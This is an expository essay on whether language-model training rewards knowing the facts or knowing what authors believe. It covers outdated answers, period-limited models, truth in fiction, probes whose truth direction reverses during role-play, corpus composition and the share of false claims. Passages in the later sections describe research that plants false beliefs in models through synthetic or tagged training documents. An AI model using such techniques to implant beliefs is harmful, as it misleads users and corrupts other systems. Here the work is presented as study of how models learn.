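Even a model that has learned about a change may keep giving the old answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 reform, which merged many administrative units. When asked undated questions about units that had been absorbed into others, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer at least 89 percent of the time. The other four did so 6 to 70 percent of the time, and adding a date after the reform lowered their range to 0 to 38 percent. According to *ViAdminShift*, an undated question would make most of the models that know about the reform look outdated.

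These models had been post-trained, but next-token prediction would encourage the same default. Far more pages describe the old map than the new one, so a predictor should assign the old answer a higher probability when a question about the map is undated.

Old text can also outweigh new text on claims that were never true. *Asking For An Old Friend* tested eight models on medical questions where new evidence had changed the accepted answer. The models often gave the old answer, and the paper attributes this to the amount of older literature in the training text.

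### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a certain year is not trained on later corrections. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such a model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text published between 1700 and 1913.

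Both teams measured the models' loss on short descriptions of historical events. Talkie's loss rose after its cutoff, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. TypewriterLM's loss also rose around its cutoff, while a modern Llama model's stayed roughly flat. The wording may explain part of the increase, since modern descriptions use names and expressions that didn't exist before the cutoff.

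Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found that writing style affects a model's accuracy even on questions about everyday activities such as cooking and fishing. When they had a modern model rewrite test questions about them in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern base model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. A model that does badly on text from another period may therefore be unfamiliar with how people wrote then, as well as with what they knew.

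Keeping later facts out of the training text is difficult. When asked who was president in 1936, an earlier version of talkie produced Franklin D. Roosevelt's name and a list of New Deal laws, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930. The current version can produce some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Researchers traced a TypewriterLM answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a publication that the library had cataloged under the year its first volume appeared.

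Such leaks seem to be rare. In a test that asked models to explain events and date them, the post-trained version of talkie gave fully correct answers for 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff and none after it. When the year wasn't required, it answered correctly for 0.9 percent of later events. The best version of TypewriterLM scored 6.2 percent before its cutoff and 0.1 percent after it, so its failure to describe later events is weaker evidence that its training text was free of leaks.

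Talkie has had limited success at a task it could not have learned directly from text of its era. Given a few example programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, it sometimes wrote correct new ones. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All its correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. People in 1930 knew about ciphers and subtraction, so the model was applying old ideas in an unfamiliar notation.

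A scientific discovery would be a much harder test. By 1882, astronomers had calculated that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory could explain. Next-token prediction rewards a model for predicting that number wherever it appears, but the model can memorize it without having a better theory of gravity. Levine and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has asked whether a model trained on knowledge up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

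Even events just after the cutoff are hard to predict. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) gave models a list of past US presidents and had them name the next one. GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and two newer models were wrong about every election after their training data ended. A series of models with yearly cutoffs gave Bill Clinton for the 2000 election and an answer that began "George W." for 2008, in both cases the outgoing president.

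### News articles from the future

To support the claim that better prediction will push models towards the facts, Burns imagines a future GPT trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. If it became very good at predicting articles that nobody has written yet, Burns argues, it would in an important sense understand the world better than people do, although researchers don't yet know how to extract that understanding.

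In this example, the model has to predict an event from its causes, because the event hasn't happened yet and learning what people already believe about it isn't enough. The model also needs to know what can't be predicted. Dhingra and colleagues point out that the capital of Alaska will probably be the same in twenty years, while the governor is almost impossible to predict. A good forecaster would give the current capital a high probability and spread its probability for the governor over many people.

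The articles would still depend on what future journalists believe. If a company invents its profits next year and no reporter notices, the best prediction is that the business pages will report the invented profits. To predict those articles correctly, a model that predicted the fraud would also need to predict that reporters would miss it.

Ordinary training also gives a model little practice at forecasting. Developers usually shuffle the documents, so a model may learn who won an election before it sees articles from the campaign, and it can then predict those articles with hindsight. If it saw each article once, in order of publication, training would reward it for forecasting the next day's news.

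The loss doesn't directly reward good predictions about events after the training text ends, because the text contains no news articles from those dates. Pages in the text that carry later dates are mostly fiction, mistakes or announcements of planned events. An ideal predictor of text collected up to 2026, given the start of a news report dated 3 March 2031, should therefore predict that the rest is fiction.

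## Fiction, hypotheticals and role-play

A predictor that has recognized a page as fiction still has to predict the rest of the words on it. Emily Brontë wasn't lying when she described Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*. Badura and Berto explain in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* that she was pretending to be a narrator who asserts things, without asserting anything herself. Her sentences about Heathcliff are therefore no evidence that he existed, or that she thought so.

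Some claims about fiction count as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Sherlock Holmes. We know he never existed, but we accept that he was a brilliant detective and reject the claim that he was a plodding policeman.

Novels depend on facts largely because they leave so much unstated. Brontë doesn't describe Heathcliff's clothes when he meets Catherine for the last time, but readers assume he is dressed as an eighteenth-century country gentleman. Conan Doyle put Holmes in Baker Street, so Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. A predictor that has learned the map of London is more likely to predict correctly how long Holmes takes to reach a train.

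### Two ways to fill the gaps in a story

In *Truth in fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) proposed a rule for what is true in a story beyond what its author wrote. The rule uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The relevant worlds are those in which somebody tells the same story, word for word, as known fact. They differ on everything the story leaves open, such as whether Frodo has an even number of hairs on his feet. A claim is true in the story if it holds in whichever of these worlds are closest to some reference point.

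Lewis offered two reference points:

- The actual-world analysis uses reality. Unstated things in the story are as they really are, unless the story requires a difference.
- The shared-belief analysis uses the world as the author's community believed it to be. Only open beliefs count, meaning that almost everyone holds them and almost everyone believes that almost everyone does.

The two analyses can lead to different conclusions about "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", in which Holmes concludes that a snake climbed a bell rope and killed a woman. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes an objection by Carl Gans, who wrote about snake movement in *Scientific American* in 1970. Gans identified the snake as a Russell's viper, which can't climb a rope because it can't move the way a constrictor does. On the actual-world analysis, the snake reached its victim some other way and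 Holmes was wrong. But if Conan Doyle's readers all took for granted that such snakes can climb ropes, Holmes solved the case on the shared-belief analysis.

Predicting Holmes's explanation requires information about what Conan Doyle thought snakes could do. A model that relied on correct anatomy would give the explanation too low a probability, although it would need that anatomy to predict Gans's article.

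Neither analysis is quite what a predictor needs. Badura and Berto point out that the actual-world analysis makes it true in the Holmes stories that Donald Trump wins the 2016 election, which Conan Doyle can't have had in mind. Against the shared-belief analysis, they imagine a novel with a Jewish hero, written in Nazi Germany by Kurt, an opponent of the Nazis. If racist beliefs are widespread there, the analysis makes it true in the novel that the hero is a lesser human being, which Kurt would deny. What Kurt writes depends on his own beliefs and purposes, so the community's beliefs help a predictor only as evidence about those, or about the readers he is writing for.

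### Which facts carry over into a story

Friend argues in *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds* that readers begin by assuming that everything true in reality is also true in the story, and then drop whatever the story excludes. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, for example, mice created the Earth as a computer. Readers could not work out everything else that would differ if this were true. They drop some facts about planets, but they still explain the hero's reactions by ordinary human psychology.

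Friend supports this with experiments on reading. In one story, Tom steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works, and later learns that Joe lost his job over it. Participants read a further sentence faster if it mentioned Tom's guilt than if it mentioned pride or shyness, although the story hadn't named any emotion. In another experiment, they only had to read one word aloud after the story, and they were slower if the word didn't match the implied emotion, so they had evidently inferred the emotion while reading the story.

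Readers get other background from fiction itself. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis gives the example of Scrulch, a dragon who breathes fire even if his tale hardly mentions it. Readers combine stories about dragons much as historians combine sources.

A predictor needs some way to mark which world a passage describes and to know which facts hold there. In a hypothetical collection, half the passages come from magazines and half from fantasy novels set in England. After "Out of the dragon's mouth came", 99 percent of the magazine writers write "saliva", because they are describing Komodo dragons, and 90 percent of the novelists write "fire". The rest of each group write the other word. In both kinds of text, 99 percent of authors write that the road from London to York runs north, and the rest write that it runs south.

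| Predictor | Loss on "fire" or "saliva" (bits) | Loss on "north" or "south" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Treats every passage as factual | 3.03 | 0.08 |
| Can't recognize novels, but knows how common each word is overall | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Recognizes novels and ignores real geography in them | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Recognizes novels and uses real geography in them | 0.27 | 0.08 |

Some texts need more than one marker. Lewis discusses a song whose singer plays Ugly Dave, an old Australian stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. Dave is fictional, and within the song he is lying. To predict the next verse, it helps to know both what a stockman's work involves and that Dave will claim to excel at it.

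Hypotheticals usually depend on facts more strictly than novels do. Suppose a physics textbook asks how long a year would last if the Earth were twice as far from the Sun. The premise is false, but the answer, about 2.8 years, follows from the actual laws of motion. The textbook's author intends the answer to be correct given the premise, so a model that has learned those laws can predict it even if nobody has asked the question before.

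Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, measured what training on novels adds. They trained two versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words from the text on both sides. One was trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On novels outside both training sets, the version trained partly on novels correctly guessed 66 percent of the missing words, against 54 percent for the other, and its loss was 1.03 bits per word lower. On Wikipedia it did slightly worse (63 percent against 65), perhaps partly because it was trained on less Wikipedia text.

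Even on Wikipedia, though, the version trained on fiction was better at words such as "she", "want", "know" and "would". It was worse at names, including "Michelle" and "Ronnie". Style and vocabulary must account for a lot of the 1.03 bits, but these words suggest that the model also learned something from novels about how people talk and think, which carries over to factual text in a way that the names of fictional people don't.

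### A factuality direction that reverses

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a truth direction keeps its meaning when a model takes on a role. They mainly used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that Google had post-trained as an assistant, so their results are only indirect evidence about base models.

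They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, with "yes" correct as often as "no". They then gave the model each question with each of the two answers and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A logistic regression, a common type of probe, learned from 90 percent of the questions to tell factual answers from false ones. The researchers kept the other 10 percent for testing. For each set of questions, they calculated

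margin = Σ [score(factual answer) − score(false answer)]

where the sum runs over the questions. A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual to the probe than the true ones.

Lampinen and colleagues' first probe failed when they put a short conversation before the questions. In it, a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. With this conversation added, the margin became negative. The probe may have been detecting the answer expected of the model, which is usually the true one because post-training encourages truthful answers. The researchers therefore fitted a new probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day conversation, labeling the true answer as factual in both cases. They used this more robust probe from then on.

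They then placed longer conversations before the questions. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers presented the model's lines as Gemma's.

For general questions, the margin stayed roughly the same throughout. For questions tied to the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. Gemma's answers changed in much the same way, as the percentages of correct answers show:

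| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The correct answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer test.

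The reversal also happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two models, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on which model was speaking. In the chakras conversation, the margin partly recovered after the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter version.

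Stories that the model supplied at a user's request had much less effect. A story about a civilization living inside the Sun hardly changed the margin. One about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did.

An ideal predictor might well show the same difference. After a story ends, the next question comes from someone outside it, so the answer should fit the real world. In the chakras conversation, the speaker who made the strange claims speaks next and will probably stand by them.

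### Playing a role, or a probe that measures something else

Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals fit an account that Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed mainly for base models in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). On this account, a model is a simulator that can produce many characters. The simulator has no beliefs of its own, but a character can appear to have them. Many characters usually fit the text so far, and each new sentence narrows the range.

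Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot claims to have thought of an object, and a person tries to guess it. If the person gives up, asks for the answer and then has the software generate that reply again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. It never settled on one. (They note that a chatbot could do so by recording the object in a hidden note.)

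The account also covers mistakes that look sincere. A chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might name France as the champions. According to Shanahan and colleagues, the chatbot is playing a knowledgeable person from 2018 rather than stating a belief. On the role-play reading, Gemma's activations change to fit the character who is speaking, while its knowledge stays the same. The scripted argument supports this reading, because the margin changed sides whenever the speaker did.

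The probe may have measured something other than belief or factuality, such as what the current speaker would endorse, that coincides with truth in the settings used to fit it. The opposite-day control rules out only one such alternative. When the model criticized its replies about chakras, the probe's margin for general questions also fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8 percent of them correctly, so the direction the probe found doesn't always track the model's answers.

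Jayabahu's number game gives another reason for caution, because a probe trained on more varied conversations recovered a truth that another probe had missed. Similarly, a probe trained on conversations like the one about chakras might show that Gemma still represents the claims about chakras as false.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the direction affects what the model answers, because they took their main measurements after the answer had appeared. In a separate experiment, they shifted the activations just before the answer, in a direction that normally makes "yes" more likely. The same shift made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation, but worked roughly as usual after the conversation about consciousness. They also tried the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, which often did worse than chance after a long conversation, even on general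 questions.

The two readings are compatible. A direction that tracks what the current speaker would endorse would reverse whenever the speaker's position did, and it would help prediction because the speaker's position affects what comes next. But a role may not be enough to cause a reversal. When Sturgeon and colleagues had models play historical characters, the representations of falsehoods that the character would have accepted barely moved towards those of true statements. In the chakras conversation, the model's earlier lines already contained the strange claims, and this may matter more than the role.

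### Whether fiction leaks into factual answers

If a model keeps stories separate from reality, invented claims in its training text shouldn't affect its answers about the real world. In Penman's experiments, a model accepted that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic race even though every document contained warnings. This suggests that the separation can fail.

Base models also learn invented facts from documents that look like ordinary web pages. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events, people and places and write about them in the style of news articles, encyclopedia entries, blog posts, corporate documents and social media feeds. They trained Llama and Gemma base models on a mixture of 5 percent invented material and 95 percent ordinary web text. The models got better at answering questions about the events. GPT-4o couldn't answer these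 questions without seeing the documents. Plain lists of the invented facts helped least, and varied documents helped more.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that the models may have learned what the invented material is generally like rather than the individual facts. The experiment also tests fake news more than fiction. Nothing in a realistic article about an invented event shows that somebody made it up, so even an ideal predictor would treat it as news. The invented material didn't contradict anything the models had already learned, either.

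A marker can limit the leakage. When Slocum and colleagues planted false facts, they put a short tag in front of each document and mixed in ordinary web pages. These two steps made the model less likely to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. It still used the fact where it was relevant, so the marker didn't confine the claim to a separate world.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, each training document began with a marker stating the false fact that the document assumed. The documents covered many different facts, and the more facts the training included, the more often the model accepted new ones stated in its prompt. This makes sense in terms of the loss, because the opening statement helps to predict the rest of the document, whereas Penman's warnings hardly helped.

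Famous fiction would make a better test of leakage than invented news, because it probably appears many times in a model's training data, in clearly fictional settings. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) collects suitable statements about fictional cities, fictional drugs and words in invented languages such as Dothraki, and classifies them as neither true nor false. Ying and colleagues' probes, by contrast, grouped truth within fiction with other kinds of truth.

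Some leakage from fiction is useful for prediction. Lewis points out that authors and readers may both understand that a story's general background matches what the author believes, so readers can learn facts from it. A model could learn from Victorian novels how people traveled around London, which would help it predict Victorian newspapers. But Lewis also warns that such an author may be mistaken or may want to mislead. For example, someone who had learned about vipers only from Conan Doyle would wrongly believe that they can climb ropes.

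## How much training text depends on whether its claims are true

Novels, press releases and encyclopedia entries depend on the facts to different degrees, so what training rewards overall depends on how much of each a model learns from. Most training text comes from billions of web pages that are not labeled by kind of text.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) labeled a collection of this kind. They started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and removed junk and duplicates, which left 200 billion. They used a large language model to sort a sample of the pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, then trained smaller models on those labels and used them to label the whole collection.

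No topic dominates. The largest are entertainment (8.1 percent of tokens), politics (7.9), finance and business (7.5), sports and fitness (7.3) and health (6.5). Science and technology make up 4.1 percent, while religion and social life make up 4.8 percent each. Formats are less evenly distributed, and how a text depends on truth is easier to judge from its format than from its topic.

### Four kinds of web text

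The table sorts the 24 formats into four groups. The percentages come from Wettig and colleagues, but the grouping is a rough judgment about what would happen to the text if its claims were false.

| Group | Formats, with their share of tokens (percent) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Follows fact closely | News articles 9.0, knowledge articles 3.6, tutorials 3.6, academic writing 2.7, customer support 0.8, documentation 0.6, FAQs 0.4 | 20.7 |
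| Follows the author's belief | Personal blogs 22.9, comment sections 8.3, essays and other nonfiction 6.6, listicles 3.1, transcripts of speech 2.5, user reviews 1.9, personal "about" pages 1.1, question-and-answer forums 0.8 | 47.2 |
| Mostly indifferent to truth | Product pages 11.5, content listings 7.9, organizations' announcements 3.4, spam and ads 2.2, creative writing 1.9, organizations' "about" pages 1.7, truncated pages 0.9, legal notices 0.6 | 30.1 |
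| Produced by the world | Structured data 2.1 | 2.1 |

In the first group, somebody usually checks the text before publication, or readers soon notice errors, as they would with a recipe that doesn't work. In the second group, bloggers and commenters mostly write what they think, and nobody checks it. Their text can still be mostly true, since a blogger describing yesterday's hike is probably right about where it went. The third group would read much the same if its claims were false. The last group is even smaller than it looks, because "structured data" includes glossaries and dictionaries as well as tables of measurements.

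Several formats could be classified differently. The width on a chair's product page is normally accurate, but "the most comfortable chair you'll ever own" doesn't depend on the chair. Counting product pages as text that follows fact would raise that group's share to 32 percent. Counting news as text that follows belief would lower it to 12 percent.

The labels are also imperfect. The large model was confident about the format of only 79 percent of the pages in a test sample, and the small model labeled 8 percent of those pages differently.

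### What quality filters keep

Before training on a collection like this, developers usually apply a quality filter, a program that scores each page and discards those with low scores. Wettig and colleagues tried two common filters on their 200 billion tokens, keeping the 30 billion that scored highest on each. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, using a small model trained on a larger model's ratings. DCLM-fasttext gives high scores to pages whose wording resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

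| Group | Before filtering (percent) | After FineWeb-Edu (percent) | After DCLM-fasttext (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fact closely | 20.7 | 41.0 | 23.6 |
| Follows the author's belief | 47.2 | 40.4 | 61.8 |
| Mostly indifferent to truth | 30.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| Produced by the world | 2.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

FineWeb-Edu nearly doubles the share of text that follows fact closely. Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia entries, rise from 3.6 to 15.2 percent and academic writing from 2.7 to 9.7 percent. Science and technology become almost four times as common, while entertainment falls from 8.1 to 1.6 percent. DCLM-fasttext favors reference text too, but it also raises the share of comment sections from 8.3 to 12.4 percent and creative writing from 1.9 to 5.4 percent. Both filters remove most product pages.

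Neither filter checks whether a page's claims are true. A clear, well-organized page arguing that fluoride in drinking water causes cancer could score well for educational value. Wettig and colleagues point out that their categories don't capture factual errors either, so the shift towards reference text isn't evidence that the remaining blogs or articles contain fewer errors.

Filters can remove most of the available text. The developers of the model in *OPEN-1B* (2026) kept only the FineWeb-Edu pages with an educational score of at least 3, roughly a quarter of them. Some filters remove text whose content comes from the world rather than from an author's beliefs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers of the OLMo 3 models discarded academic PDFs that were more than 30 percent tables or more than 20 percent numbers.

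Cleaning also changes how often a model sees each claim. OLMo 3's developers found that 67 percent of their web pages were exact copies of others and removed the copies, so a rumor copied word for word onto a thousand sites may appear only once in the training text. Versions that people retell in their own words are more likely to remain. The developers later repeated some of the highest-scoring pages up to seven times.

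The mix of genres in training text also depends on how developers find pages. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, used a classifier to sort three older collections by genre. One was a replica of GPT-2's training text, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times. The classifier labeled 42 percent of its texts as argument and less than 1 percent as information, compared with 91 percent information for Wikipedia. In a general crawl of British sites, it labeled 19 percent as argument and 11 percent as promotion.

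### Code, papers, books and synthetic text

Developers add other sources to the filtered web pages. The table shows the mixtures in *Olmo 3*, *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026). It also shows Marin, an open mixture, using figures from *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026). Dashes mark shares that these papers don't give in a comparable form.

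| Training mixture | Web (percent) | Code (percent) | Academic text (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, first phase | 92.6 | 6.1 | – |
| OLMo 3, first stage | 76.1 | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| A.X K2, first stage | 69.9 | 8.6 | 16.7 |
| A.X K2, second stage | 25.8 | 18.8 | 14.6 |
| German–English model, first phase | About 50 | About 15 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, first phase | About 49 | – | – |

Web text dominates early in training, and its share often falls later. But A.X K2's second training stage used only 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 6.4 trillion in its first.

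Books are scarce in these mixtures. The only listed source of books in OLMo 3's first stage is Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks. Wikibooks and Wikipedia together supply 0.04 percent of the tokens.

Code doesn't fit neatly into any of the four groups. A comment above a function expresses the programmer's belief about what it does, but if the function does something else, it will often fail, and someone may fix it. If we count code, mathematics, academic papers and Wikipedia as text that follows fact closely, they contribute 24 percent of OLMo 3's first stage. The web part adds about 18 percentage points if it has the same mix of formats as DCLM-fasttext's selection, which is plausible because OLMo 3's filter was trained on similar examples. The total is then about 42 percent, twice the share in the unfiltered web collection. The true figure may be higher because the developers also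 favored pages about science.

A growing part of the mixture is synthetic text, which language models write for training. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web text. *K2-V2* (2025) describes roughly 950 billion words of questions and answers that a model wrote from existing documents. About 58 percent of the 100 billion tokens in OLMo 3's short second stage are synthetic.

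A page rephrased by a model keeps the original author's claims, including the false ones, and the model may add errors. Predicting such a page rewards the model being trained for learning what the original author believed and which errors the rephrasing model tends to make.

### How often claims are false

Published error rates range from a few percent to over three quarters, mainly because they cover very different claims.

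The highest rate comes from professional fact-checkers. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyzes a database of about 251,000 claims checked by journalists, who rated more than 75 percent of them false or misleading. Fact-checkers choose claims that look suspicious and might do harm, so this rate doesn't apply to text in general.

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, picked 12 medical claims that researchers have disputed or debunked. They searched three public collections of training text for documents that mentioned both halves of each claim, such as "vaccines" and "autism". For each claim, GPT-4o then judged the stance of up to 100 documents in which the two terms appeared close together. The table shows what share of the documents that took a side supported the claim.

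| Claim | Dolma | C4 | RedPajama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy helps with arthritis | 66% | 95% | 54% |
| Fluoridated water increases the risk of cancer | 61% | 75% | 56% |
| The Gerson diet treats cancer | 52% | 50% | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 54% | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 4% | 10% |

In Dolma, the training text of the first OLMo models, only the top three of these claims had majority support. The six of the 12 claims that the table omits had between 6 and 30 percent support. Famous falsehoods, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, attract many rebuttals, while few people write against magnet therapy. Most of the support came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles.

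A false claim can make up a noticeable share of the text on a topic even when doctors agree that it is false. Among Dolma documents that took a side on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective against measles, 17 percent were against, often because they described personal experiences.

Jia and colleagues also asked models about the claims. For two models, false answers tracked the share of documents supporting a claim more closely than the number of such documents. None of the three models with public training text denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the most support. That covers only two claims, and post-training may have affected those models' answers, but the results fit the earlier evidence that a shared error does the most damage when it appears more often than the truth.

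Error rates in synthetic text are just as hard to generalize. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports that 11 of 40 synthetic training answers contained at least one clearly false claim. The sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 16 to 43 percent, and the only judge was another language model. The count is also per answer, so an answer with one false claim out of ten counts as wrong.

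### An open estimate

None of these rates covers ordinary claims on ordinary web pages. A rough estimate of how much text separates fact from common belief needs two quantities:

- f is the share of tokens that complete a checkable claim, such as "1889" in "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889".
- e is the share of those claims for which the usual assertion is false.

Their product, f × e, is the share of tokens for which a predictor based on the facts and one based on common opinion would make different predictions.

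In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) had a model mark facts about named people, places and things, such as Napoleon's date of birth, in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The model marked 54.6 million facts, or one for every 55 tokens. If three tokens complete each fact, a starting estimate for f is about 5.5 percent.

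This value may be too high for the web as a whole, because most pages contain fewer facts than Wikipedia, or too low, because the count leaves out general claims such as the one about fluoride. The middle estimate below uses 5 percent. The low estimate uses 1 percent, which would be reasonable if most blogs and product pages make few checkable claims.

Chatbot answers give a high value for f. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found factual statements in 277 of 311 sentences, or 89 percent. If every sentence has 20 tokens, and three tokens in each factual sentence complete a claim, f is about 13 percent.

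The value of e is much less certain. Even among the 12 medical claims, which Jia and colleagues chose because they were disputed, the false side had a majority in Dolma for only a quarter. If one checkable claim in 25 concerns something that people commonly dispute or misunderstand, and the false side has the majority for a quarter of those, then e is 1 percent. The one in 25 is a guess, so the table also includes results for 0.1 and 5 percent. The last column gives each result for the 5.93 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's first-stage mixture.

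| f | e | Share of tokens where the usual claim is false | Tokens out of 5.93 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 59 million |
| 13% | 0.1% | 0.013% (1 in 7,700) | 770 million |
| 5% | 1% | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 3 billion |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) | 3 billion |
| 13% | 5% | 0.65% (1 in 150) | 39 billion |

The highest result is 650 times the lowest, mostly because e varies by a factor of 50, while f varies by a factor of 13. Checking a random sample of claims from training text against the facts would therefore improve the estimate more than counting claims more carefully.

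The medical claims suggest that the middle estimate may be too high. According to Jia and colleagues' figures, about 97,000 documents in Dolma support one or another of the 12 claims. At 1,000 tokens each, these documents would make up 0.004 percent of Dolma's 2.3 trillion tokens. Reaching 0.05 percent would take about 140 equally popular false claims, even if every word in the documents counted. If only the few tokens that complete each claim counted, it would take many thousands. There may be that many, since people also share errors about quotations, local history and how to remove stains, but nobody has counted them.

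Under the middle assumptions, 5 percent of tokens complete a checkable claim, and the usual assertion is true for 99 percent of those claims. Facts strongly influence what people write in those cases, but a model can predict the text equally well by learning when people say the Eiffel Tower opened or by learning when it did open, so training on these tokens can't reward one over the other.

The estimate leaves out some text that distinguishes modeling the world from modeling what authors believe, such as corrections and the results of new experiments. False claims may also cluster in certain documents, so recognizing an error could help a model predict other text in the same document as well as the words that complete the error.

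### Whether so few tokens can matter

The middle estimate, one in 2,000 tokens, is a small share of the corpus but still amounts to 3 billion tokens. By comparison, when Slocum and colleagues planted false beliefs by fine-tuning, each belief usually took 1 to 5 million tokens. However, the 3 billion tokens are spread over a huge number of claims and mixed with all the other training text.

Zhao and colleagues showed more directly that a few percent of tokens can have a large effect. They inserted each marked fact into the training text just before it appeared, as if the model had looked it up in a database, and left the inserted words out of the loss. The model could then copy the fact instead of remembering it. With the database switched off, a model with 382 million parameters completed 38.5 percent of factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0 percent for one trained normally. Some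 of the drop may have come from removing a database the model had learned to rely on.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced most names in the training text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". The resulting models did little better than chance on factual questions when they had to answer from memory. When they were given a passage containing the answer, they did better than normal models, with 53.8 percent correct on one test compared with 47.7 percent. They had evidently learned to read well without learning many facts about particular people and places.

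Both experiments concern facts in general, and names are far more common than shared errors. Cohen and colleagues changed the context the models predicted from as well as the words they had to predict. Neither result shows that one token in 2,000 would be enough to make a model represent truth and common belief separately.

Training on those tokens also rewards a model for predicting the shared error. Knowing the truth helps it predict only other text, such as a doctor's reply or the results of a trial.

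A token's contribution to the loss also depends on how hard it is to predict, so the share of tokens is only a rough guide to the share of the loss. But if ordinary text strongly rewarded judging claims by whether they are true, we'd expect the OLMo 3 models that Wen and colleagues tested to have ended up using that rule, and they didn't.

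## What the remaining loss of strong predictors is spent on

A strong model already predicts grammar, stock phrases and famous facts almost perfectly, so further training can mostly improve only its other predictions. If most of the remaining loss came from facts the model hadn't learned, training would keep rewarding knowledge of the world. But most of it might come from authors' choices of words and names, which that knowledge hardly helps to predict.

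### Unpredictable text and missing knowledge

Write p for the true distribution of the next token, given the text so far, and q for the model's distribution. The model's average loss is then

L(q) = average of H(p) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the true distribution, measures how unpredictable the text is. Its average is the floor, the loss of an ideal predictor. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only if they match. In the example where 80 authors write that people use "10" percent of the brain and 20 write "100", a model that gives each number a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit. Of this, 0.72 bits come from the text's unpredictability and 0.28 bits from what the model hasn't learned.

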